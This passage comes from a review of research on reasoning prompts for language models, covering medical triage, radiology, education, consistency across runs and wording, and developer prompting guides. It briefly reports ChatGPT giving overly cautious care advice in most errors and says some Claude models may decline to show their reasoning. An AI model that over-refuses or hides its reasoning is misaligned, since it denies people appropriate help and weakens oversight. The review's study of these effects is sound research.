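Measuring accuracy against an agreed answer avoids some of these problems. Kopka and Feufel (2026) measured accuracy this way in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, which tested two prompts that are much closer to cognitive-behaviour prompts. They based the prompts on naturalistic decision-making, the study of how people make real decisions with incomplete information.

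The "recognition-primed" prompt tells the model to check whether the situation matches a typical case, choose the usual action, imagine carrying it out, and change it if it wouldn't work. The "data-frame" prompt tells the model to form an interpretation, look for details that don't fit, and consider other interpretations if necessary. Both include a kind of verification, and revising a failed interpretation resembles backtracking.

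The test used 45 symptom descriptions that people had posted on a medical advice website. For each description, the model had to recommend emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answers. Ten versions of ChatGPT answered every description ten times with each prompt, giving 13,500 answers.

| Right answer | Cases | Plain prompt (% correct) | Recognition-primed (% correct) | Data-frame (% correct) |
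|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 2 | 100 | 98–99 | 98–99 |
| Doctor's appointment | 30 | 82.5 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Self-care | 13 | 13.4 | 29.8 | 24.6 |
| All cases | 45 | 63.3 | 67.6 | 66.7 |

The overall gain comes almost entirely from the 13 self-care cases. ChatGPT tends to be too cautious, and in 88 per cent of all errors it recommended more urgent care than necessary. The new prompts made it somewhat less cautious. A one-sentence warning against excessive caution might have had the same effect, but the study didn't test one.

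Less caution can also make advice worse for patients who need care. With the recognition-primed prompt, GPT-4.1 rose from 0 to 57 correct answers out of 130 (43.8 per cent) on self-care cases, but fell from 270 to 250 out of 300 (90 to 83.3 per cent) on cases that needed an appointment. With the data-frame prompt, it failed to recommend emergency care in 4 of its 20 answers to the two emergencies. Average accuracy gives each of those failures the same weight as recommending an unnecessary appointment. Kopka and Feufel warn that two emergencies are too few to support any conclusion about safety.

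The study also had no chain-of-thought condition. The plain prompt asked only for a classification, while the other two asked for a written analysis first. Kopka and Feufel argue that written reasoning can't fully explain the gains because models with built-in reasoning also improved. Their statistical analysis even shows a larger improvement, measured in odds, for those models.

In percentage points, however, the five models without built-in reasoning gained more from the recognition-primed prompt (6.1 on average) than the five with built-in reasoning (2.7). This suggests that much of the benefit may come from writing any analysis at all. The 2.7-point gain is better evidence for the specific instructions, although the prompt could also have produced it by making the models recommend self-care more often in general. Neither version of GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, showed a clear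 gain with either prompt, and both versions almost never recommended self-care.

The new prompts didn't make the advice more consistent from run to run. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, GPT-4.1's consistency fell from 0.96 with the plain prompt to 0.78 with the recognition-primed one. It was consistent with the plain prompt partly because it never gave the correct self-care advice. Across all models, the share of cases with at least one right answer in ten runs rose from 73.1 to 82.2 per cent. That is about twice the gain in average accuracy, which is the gain a user who asks only once can expect.

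No patients took part. Kopka and Feufel say their results can't show whether the prompts would lead people to make better decisions about their care.

### Imitating a clinician's reasoning

When GPT-4 was new, physicians tried prompts that imitated four ways of making a diagnosis: comparing possible conditions, analysing the signs, relying on intuition, and updating the probability of each disease as evidence comes in. On 498 questions adapted from American medical licensing examinations, GPT-4 scored between 72 and 78 per cent with these prompts and 76 per cent with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had done significantly worse with two of the four than with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4 could therefore write like a clinician without losing accuracy, but doing so didn't make it more accurate.

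The physicians hoped such explanations would help doctors decide which answers to trust. Two of them checked 100 explanations without seeing the questions. They found a false statement or faulty logic in 65 per cent of the explanations for wrong answers and 18 per cent of those for right ones.

This is a useful signal, but a doctor couldn't rely on it alone. Suppose 78 of the 100 answers were right. About 14 right answers and 14 wrong ones would then have a flawed explanation. A doctor who rejected all of these would discard as many right answers as wrong ones, and would still accept about 8 of the 22 wrong answers because their explanations looked sound.

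*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* calls the choice of prompt "a core determinant of both diagnostic accuracy and narrative quality", but reports no overall difference in accuracy across the methods it compared.

### Sounding like the teacher

In education, *Cog-CoT* (Muzli, Anggraini and Purwitasari, 2026) bases its subgoals on Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of six kinds of thinking that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. The program classifies a question by level and has a model write a sub-question for each level up to that one. The model answers the sub-questions, the program compares the reasoning steps with relevant passages it has retrieved, and a final model call combines the answers.

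Muzli and colleagues tested three small models on 120 questions from Indonesian social studies. Practising teachers had written reference answers, but no teacher rated the models' output. A program converted each answer into numbers meant to represent its meaning, then scored how similar the model's answer was to the teacher's, with 1 as the highest score. The three models averaged 0.75 to 0.78 with a plain prompt, 0.70 to 0.72 with chain-of-thought and about 0.81 with Cog-CoT.

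In one of their examples, the scores differ even though every answer reaches the same conclusion as the teacher's. The question is whether climate or time zones have more effect on daily economic life in Indonesia, and the teacher's answer is climate. All three methods also gave climate, but the plain answer scored 0.710, the chain-of-thought answer 0.665 and the Cog-CoT answer 0.810. Unlike the teacher's answer, the chain-of-thought answer restated the question and numbered its steps. The differences in score reflect wording, detail and layout, not correctness.

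A wrong answer might also score high. One that swapped "climate" and "time zones" throughout would still share nearly all its words with the teacher's answer. The measure is even less suited to creative tasks, where a good answer need not resemble the teacher's. When the task was to design a campaign slogan about the shortage of habitable land, the plain prompt scored 0.751 and Cog-CoT scored 0.552.

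The comparison with a plain prompt was also uneven, because only Cog-CoT received the retrieved passages. In a test on part of the question set, Muzli and colleagues switched the components on separately:

| Components | Similarity to the teacher's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.801 |
| Bloom levels only | 0.749 |
| Retrieved passages only | 0.835 |
| Passages and Bloom levels | 0.808 |
| Passages and step checks | 0.841 |
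| Complete Cog-CoT | 0.800 |

Here the complete system did no better than the bare model, and the subgoals based on Bloom's levels lowered the score with or without passages. In a separate test, removing the sub-questions from the complete system lowered its score from 0.812 to 0.798, which suggests they help a little. The only consistent finding across the two tests is that the passages matter.

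The software that checks each step against the passages also scores the final answer, so the system selects text using a measure close to the one it will be judged by. Most steps failed the check, including 93 per cent of those written by one model, and the program then kept the best-scoring attempt anyway. One step, which gave the year an organisation was founded, failed because a short fact doesn't resemble a long passage.

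Muzli and colleagues' figures show that Cog-CoT did worse than a tree-of-thought method on four of five measures, although their text says it did better on four. They list ratings by teachers as future work.

### Quality scores that include correctness

Ghosh (2026), in *Less Back-and-Forth*, had people rate answers to everyday requests, with two tasks each for summarising, explaining, planning and coding. The study ran each task with three kinds of prompt on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, for a total of 72 trials. Answers to short, raw prompts averaged 5.67 points out of 8, compared with 6.67 for prompts that told the chatbot to ask questions first and 7.50 for prompts rewritten with a checklist.

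The checklist covers the chatbot's role or rules, the context and the answer format, but not how to reason. Using it also changes the task. "Plan a vacation in Europe" becomes a request for a seven-day trip for two adults, with a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian-friendly food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" becomes a request for a Python program that recognises palindromes. Coding scores rose the most, from 4.67 to 7.83, as might be expected, since the raw request didn't specify what the code should do.

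Three people each ran one of the chatbots and scored its answers, so differences between the chatbots can't be separated from differences between the scorers. The scorers also knew which prompt they had used.

The score itself gives up to two points each for completing the task, correctness, following instructions and clarity. An answer can therefore become less correct and still score higher, as in this invented example of two summaries of the same article:

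| Criterion | Long summary with every fact right | Tidy summary with one shaky claim |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | 2 | 2 |
| Correctness | 2 | 1 |
| Follows instructions | 1 | 2 |
| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

Ghosh reports only total scores, so readers can't tell how much of the checklist's advantage came from correctness. Separate scores would also help readers interpret the clinicians' liking for Dual-Inf's explanations and the 580 comparisons that favoured three-phase reasoning.

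### Testing whether the output helps

A more direct test is to give the output to its intended users and see whether they do better. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) did this with 101 radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The table compares their design with those of the other experiments in this section whose papers give the number of models and prompts used.

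| Field | Models | Prompts compared | How the researchers judged the output | Measured later use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment | 1 | 3 | Ratings by two specialists and GPT-4o | No |
| Advice on seeking care | 10 | 3 | Match with two physicians' agreed answer | No |
| Medical examination questions | 2 | 5, plus a plain prompt for GPT-3.5 | Physicians marked the diagnoses | No |
| Social studies | 3 | 3 main methods | Similarity to teachers' answers | No |
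| Everyday requests | 3 | 3 | Ratings by the people running the trials | No |
| Radiology | 1 | 3 | Accuracy of the radiologists who read it | Yes |

Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

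Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group. The gains were smaller and not statistically significant for the single diagnosis (5.0 points) and for the list (2.5 points), which is the format closest to how doctors normally work.

Some of the advantage came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it listed several and only the top one counted. Spitzer and colleagues found that the advantage remained after they adjusted for this difference in accuracy. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

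They suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice mistakes. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30 per cent of the time if it came with a step-by-step explanation and 63 to 80 per cent of the time if it headed a list. But those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice only 25 to 31 per cent of the time, so the reasoning helped only in comparison with the list.

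The radiologists also seemed to pay little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. In the step-by-step group, they accepted correct diagnoses 91 per cent of the time when the explanation was correct and 94 per cent when it contained errors. They rated all three forms of output as about equally helpful, even though only the step-by-step form clearly improved their diagnoses.

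## Repeated runs, changed wording and newer models

Most of the gains described so far come from one wording of each prompt, and many come from a single run. People who adopt such a prompt will use it many times, change a few words to suit their task, and eventually move to a newer model, so the gain is useful to them only if it persists in all three cases.

### Twenty-five runs per question

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models each of 198 graduate-level science questions 25 times per prompt. The instruction they tested, "Think step by step," includes none of the four behaviours, so the results apply to cognitive-behaviour prompts only by analogy.

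The comparison prompt told the models to answer "without any explanation or thinking". For each prompt, the researchers calculated average accuracy and counted how many questions a model got right in at least 51 per cent, at least 90 per cent and all of its runs. The table shows how "Think step by step" changed two of these measures.

| Model | Built-in reasoning? | Average accuracy (points) | Questions right in all 25 runs (points) |
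|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 | Significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o | No | Between +4.4 and +11.7 | No significant change |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) | Significant fall |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 | No significant change |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

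Gemini 1.5 Pro became more accurate on average, but the number of questions it got right in every run fell by 34. As in the earlier comparison of two made-up prompts, average accuracy can rise while consistency falls. If a model's success rate on a question drops from 100 to 97 per cent, its chance of giving 25 right answers in a row drops to 47 per cent. A study with one run per question would have found higher scores for all five older models but missed the loss of consistency in three of them.

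The older models' gains also depend on an unusually harsh baseline, a prompt that forbade reasoning. In a third condition, with no instruction about reasoning, many models worked through the problem anyway, so part of the 4 to 14 points reflects the harm done by forbidding reasoning. This condition is closer to a plain prompt, but it also left out the line specifying the answer format, so it isn't a clean comparison either.

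For the three reasoning models, the instruction changed average accuracy by about 3 points in either direction and made responses take 20 to 80 per cent longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds. The only notable improvement at any threshold was for o4-mini, which got 11 more questions right in a majority of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 14 fewer questions right in at least 90 per cent of runs and 26 fewer right in every run.

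Meincke and colleagues also tried other wordings of the four-word chain-of-thought request and found negligible differences. Wording could matter much more in a prompt that describes several behaviours, an order for them and an answer format.

### How much wording can matter

NVIDIA reports that the accuracy of early versions of its Nemotron models changed by as much as 15 points when only the phrasing of the prompts changed (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026, *NeMo Data Designer*). It then trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a mixture in which the instructions in 75 per cent of prompts varied in tone, strictness, length and order. This roughly halved the variation on tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. If the largest change also halved, it would still be 7 or 8 points, more than many of the gains researchers have credited to reasoning prompts.

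A change of wording can also affect whether a model answers or declines. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,080 questions, including 213 made-up or incomplete ones that a model should decline to answer. Their reliability score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly or rightly declines. Three of their prompts offered the same choice between answering and declining, in different words and layouts.

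| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.355 | 0.382 |
| Compact | 0.444 | 0.384 |
| With extra markers around each part | 0.409 | 0.309 |

Llama's full range was wider, from 0.28 to 0.44, but the lowest score came from a fourth prompt that told the model to give its best guess. That is a different task, so the 9-point range in the table is a fairer measure of the effect of rewording. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation between runs can't explain the differences.

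With the compact prompt, Llama gave 34 fewer right answers than with the standard one, but correctly declined 131 more questions. The change of prompt can't have altered Llama's knowledge, only how readily it abstains. One possible reason is that the standard prompt allowed abstention "only when" the answer was unknown, while the compact prompt began by offering the choice of answering or abstaining.

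Qwen scored about the same with the standard and compact prompts, but the third prompt lowered its score by 7 points. A test of only the first two would have missed this effect. The wording also changed which model did better, with Qwen ahead of Llama on the standard prompt and behind it on the other two.

Training reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models on 48 datasets, with several prompt templates for each dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks. After every training method they tried, the gap between the best and worst template was still 40 to 57 per cent of performance. Two specialised methods for making a model respond alike to equivalent prompts often did no better than using one template in each training step. With that simpler method, the smallest Llama model's score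 on its worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, on a scale where 1 means the output matches the reference answer.

These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks required a category or a short answer. The templates differed in structure as well as phrasing. Larger models writing long solutions may well be steadier, but the study didn't test any.

### Do explicit instructions make a prompt steadier?

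A prompt that spells out what to do might leave the model less to interpret, and so give steadier results even if it doesn't raise the average. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in a study of word choice. They had one model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, including paraphrases, changes of style, vague wording, irrelevant background and typing errors. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100.

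Instructions with high and steady scores more often contained technical terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" or "step-by-step explanation". The researchers then built a program to add both features to prompts and tested the resulting prompts on 2,000 samples per task. "Spread" in the table is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Task | Mean before | Mean after | Spread before | Spread after |
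|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The spread shrank on all six tasks, while the mean rose on four and fell on two. In creative writing, the revised prompts produced mediocre answers more consistently.

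It's unclear how much of this would carry over to cognitive-behaviour prompts. The program added technical terms and directions together, so their effects can't be separated. It also made some tasks more specific. For example, it changed a request for a function that sorts a list into a request for a particular sorting method, which makes the answers more alike. It never added an instruction to backtrack or work back from the goal.

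Part of the link between high averages and low spread, which Xie and colleagues present as a "scaling law", is simple arithmetic. On a scale that stops at 100, one failed answer among eleven good ones lowers the mean and widens the spread. Each version in the original analysis also received only one answer, so the spread includes any random variation between runs.

### A 4-point gain inside a 10-point spread

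Suppose naming the behaviours raises accuracy by 4 points, and rewording the task can change it by up to 10. The scores below are invented, and each is an average over enough runs to make random variation negligible.

| Wording of the task | Plain prompt (%) | Same wording plus the behaviours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 70 |
| 2 | 69 | 73 |
| 3 | 71 | 75 |
| 4 | 73 | 77 |
| 5 | 76 | 80 |
| Average | 71 | 75 |

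A researcher who writes one prompt of each kind, without matching the wording, could compare any of 25 pairs. The measured effect could range from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 14. The plain prompt would score higher in five pairs and tie in one.

Across all five wordings of each kind, the averages differ by 4 points. If the researcher treats the wordings as two separate groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −1.6 to 9.6, so the test doesn't show whether the two kinds differ. With ten wordings of each kind and the same spread, the interval would be about 0.4 to 7.6, which only just excludes zero.

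Matching the wordings works much better. Within each row of the table, the gain is exactly 4 points, because whatever makes a wording good or bad affects both prompts equally. In real data, the gain would vary from row to row, and the variation would show how much the benefit depends on wording.

Picking the best wording after seeing the results, by contrast, exaggerates the gain. Comparing the best behaviour prompt (80 per cent) with a typical plain one (71 per cent) gives a gain of 9 points, more than twice the true figure. The plan-and-solve experiment had this problem on its algebra questions.

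### A test that separates wording, runs and models

To test cognitive-behaviour prompts, researchers could write ten wordings of the task before seeing any results. They would use each wording in a plain prompt, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and with a description of the four behaviours. They would also write ten wordings of the request and ten of the description, one for each wording of the task. People who don't know the results would confirm that the ten wordings of each text mean the same thing. The answer format and token limit would stay fixed.

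Six models would be a reasonable minimum. They should come from several developers and include large and small models, some with reasoning switched off. A prompt that works on one model family may not work on another, and Ebouky and colleagues tried their cognitive tools only on Qwen, Llama and GPT-4.1. With 200 questions and three runs of each, the test would need 108,000 responses, not counting the length-matched controls described earlier.

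Three runs may seem few after Wharton's 25, but extra wordings are usually a better use of the same budget. For a fixed set of M questions, W wordings and N runs of each, the variance of a prompt's average score is

ω²/W + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(WNM),

where ω² is the variance between wordings, ρ is the success rate on a question with a given wording, and E is the average over questions and wordings. Take the spread from the invented example (ω is about 3.8 points) and let E[ρ(1 − ρ)] be 0.1. Ten wordings with three runs each give a standard error of about 1.3 points. Three wordings with ten runs each use the same 6,000 responses and give 2.2 points. More runs are necessary only for measuring consistency itself, such as the share of questions that a model always gets right. A smaller set of questions could serve for that.

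Each source of variation needs its own figure:

| Source | What to hold fixed | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Model, wording and question | Share of questions right in every run |
| Wording | Model and questions | Gain for each matched pair, with the best, worst and average wording |
| Model | Questions and set of wordings | Gain for each model separately |
| Questions | Model and set of wordings | Confidence interval from resampling the questions |

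Random variation between runs can look like an effect of wording. With one run on 200 questions, the best and worst of ten equivalent wordings would typically differ by about 7 percentage points in accuracy. Researchers should therefore subtract the variance due to runs from the variance they observe between wordings. The variance due to runs is E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/(NM), where ρ is the probability of answering a given question correctly and NM is the number of questions times the number of runs.

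Meng and colleagues' method would work for the last row of the table. They drew 10,000 random samples from their questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between two prompts' results each time, keeping both results for a question together. Researchers testing prompts should resample the wordings in the same way, because users will write wordings that the researchers never tried.

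The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what counts as success. One reasonable rule is that the average gain must be clearly above zero on most of the models, and the share of questions answered correctly in every run must not fall. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results show why the second condition is needed.

### What developers advise for current models

Nobody seems to have published such a test, or even a simpler comparison of cognitive-behaviour and plain prompts, for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The nearest substitute is the developers' prompting guides. The people who write these guides can try prompts on a large scale, but they mostly publish their advice without the measurements.

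The three companies largely agree that users should describe the goal and let the model plan the steps. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Fable 5.2, says that "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand. Google's *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with general instructions and adding explicit steps only if the first attempt fails.

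OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts specified the process in detail because earlier models needed help to stay on track, and that the same detail can now add noise or narrow the model's search for a solution. OpenAI makes an exception for tasks where the exact path matters. Its newer *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, writing style, delegation and testing, and doesn't recommend prescribing reasoning steps. OpenAI had already told users of its early reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step", according to The Decoder.

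Developers agree less about checking. Anthropic suggests ending a prompt with a request to verify the answer against stated criteria, and reports that this reliably catches errors, especially in code and mathematics. But it tells users of Claude Opus 5 to delete such requests, because that model already checks its work and the request makes it check too much. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can test small code changes more than necessary, and supplies a prompt to limit this.

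Google recommends adding verification steps, such as reviewing the reasoning and checking the final answer. In its example, however, the user gives Gemini a false statement (that Rio de Janeiro is the capital of Brazil) and asks it to verify it. The research on blind spots found that many models correct someone else's claim more easily than they find an error in their own reasoning.

Some prompting advice discourages backtracking. Anthropic offers a prompt for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 thinks for too long. It tells the model to choose an approach, commit to it and avoid revisiting decisions unless new information contradicts its reasoning. The prompt still lets the model change course if the approach fails, so it discourages only backtracking without a clear reason.

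Agreement among three competitors is some evidence, but the guides are also meant to save time and money, and a shorter prompt can be worth recommending even if it doesn't make the output more accurate. Anthropic tells readers to run their own tests before applying a technique measured on one model to another.

### What built-in reasoning leaves for a prompt to add

An instruction can help only as much as it changes what the model does. Suppose checking an answer raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and a prompt makes a model check every answer. A model that already checked 20 per cent of its answers would gain 8 points. One that already checked 96 per cent, as Lu and colleagues' phrase counts suggest for Qwen3, would gain 0.4 points, which is less than one extra right answer on 198 questions.

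These prompts could also make a model's output less reliable. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for checking and backtracking when they lead to right answers, so a well-trained model should already tend to do both when they help. A prompt to check everything adds the most checks where the model would otherwise have skipped them, often on easy questions it already answers correctly. On those questions, checking can't improve the answer, but a false alarm could lead the model to replace it with a wrong one. This may have happened to Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Wharton test, although that prompt didn't mention checking and the researchers did not establish the cause.

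Built-in reasoning also makes the older experiments hard to repeat. OpenAI provides no setting that turns reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, and Google doesn't offer its lowest thinking level on Gemini 4. Claude Fable 5.2 always has thinking available, and Anthropic found that telling it to answer directly did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above. If a researcher gave it Wharton's two prompts at those settings, it would probably reason in response to both. Some Claude models may also decline to write out their reasoning on request, which would make it harder to see whether a prompt had changed that reasoning.

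Asking explicitly for subgoals, checking and backtracking could help more when a model's reasoning mode is off. Several smaller GPT-6 models still let users turn it off, and Anthropic recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning as a fallback when it is off. But a short request may be enough, since Llama did worse on most tasks with Elenjical and colleagues' detailed three-phase prompt than with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

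With stronger models, an instruction is more likely to help if it contains information the model doesn't have. For example, "Check that the line items add up to the total on the signed order" specifies a test that a reasoning model might not otherwise run, while "Check your work" adds nothing new. Anthropic's suggested wording has a blank for such criteria, so its reported success may be due as much to the criteria as to the request to verify. Google similarly advises developers to read the model's thoughts, find the step it misunderstood and clarify that step in the prompt.

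Prescribed steps can also help the people supervising a model. If a company must show how it reached a decision, it may want separate records of the draft, review and revision. Anthropic recommends separate calls for this, so that a developer can inspect each result before the next call. The benefit then comes from a person catching errors between calls, which a benchmark of the model's unaided final answers would not measure.

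Long research tasks are the clearest exception to the general advice against prescribing a method. For these, Anthropic still suggests telling Claude to break the task down, develop competing hypotheses, record its confidence in each and regularly criticise its own plan, which is very close to a cognitive-behaviour prompt. Anthropic expects recording confidence to improve calibration but gives no figures. Tasks this long would also be among the most expensive to repeat across ten wordings and six models.
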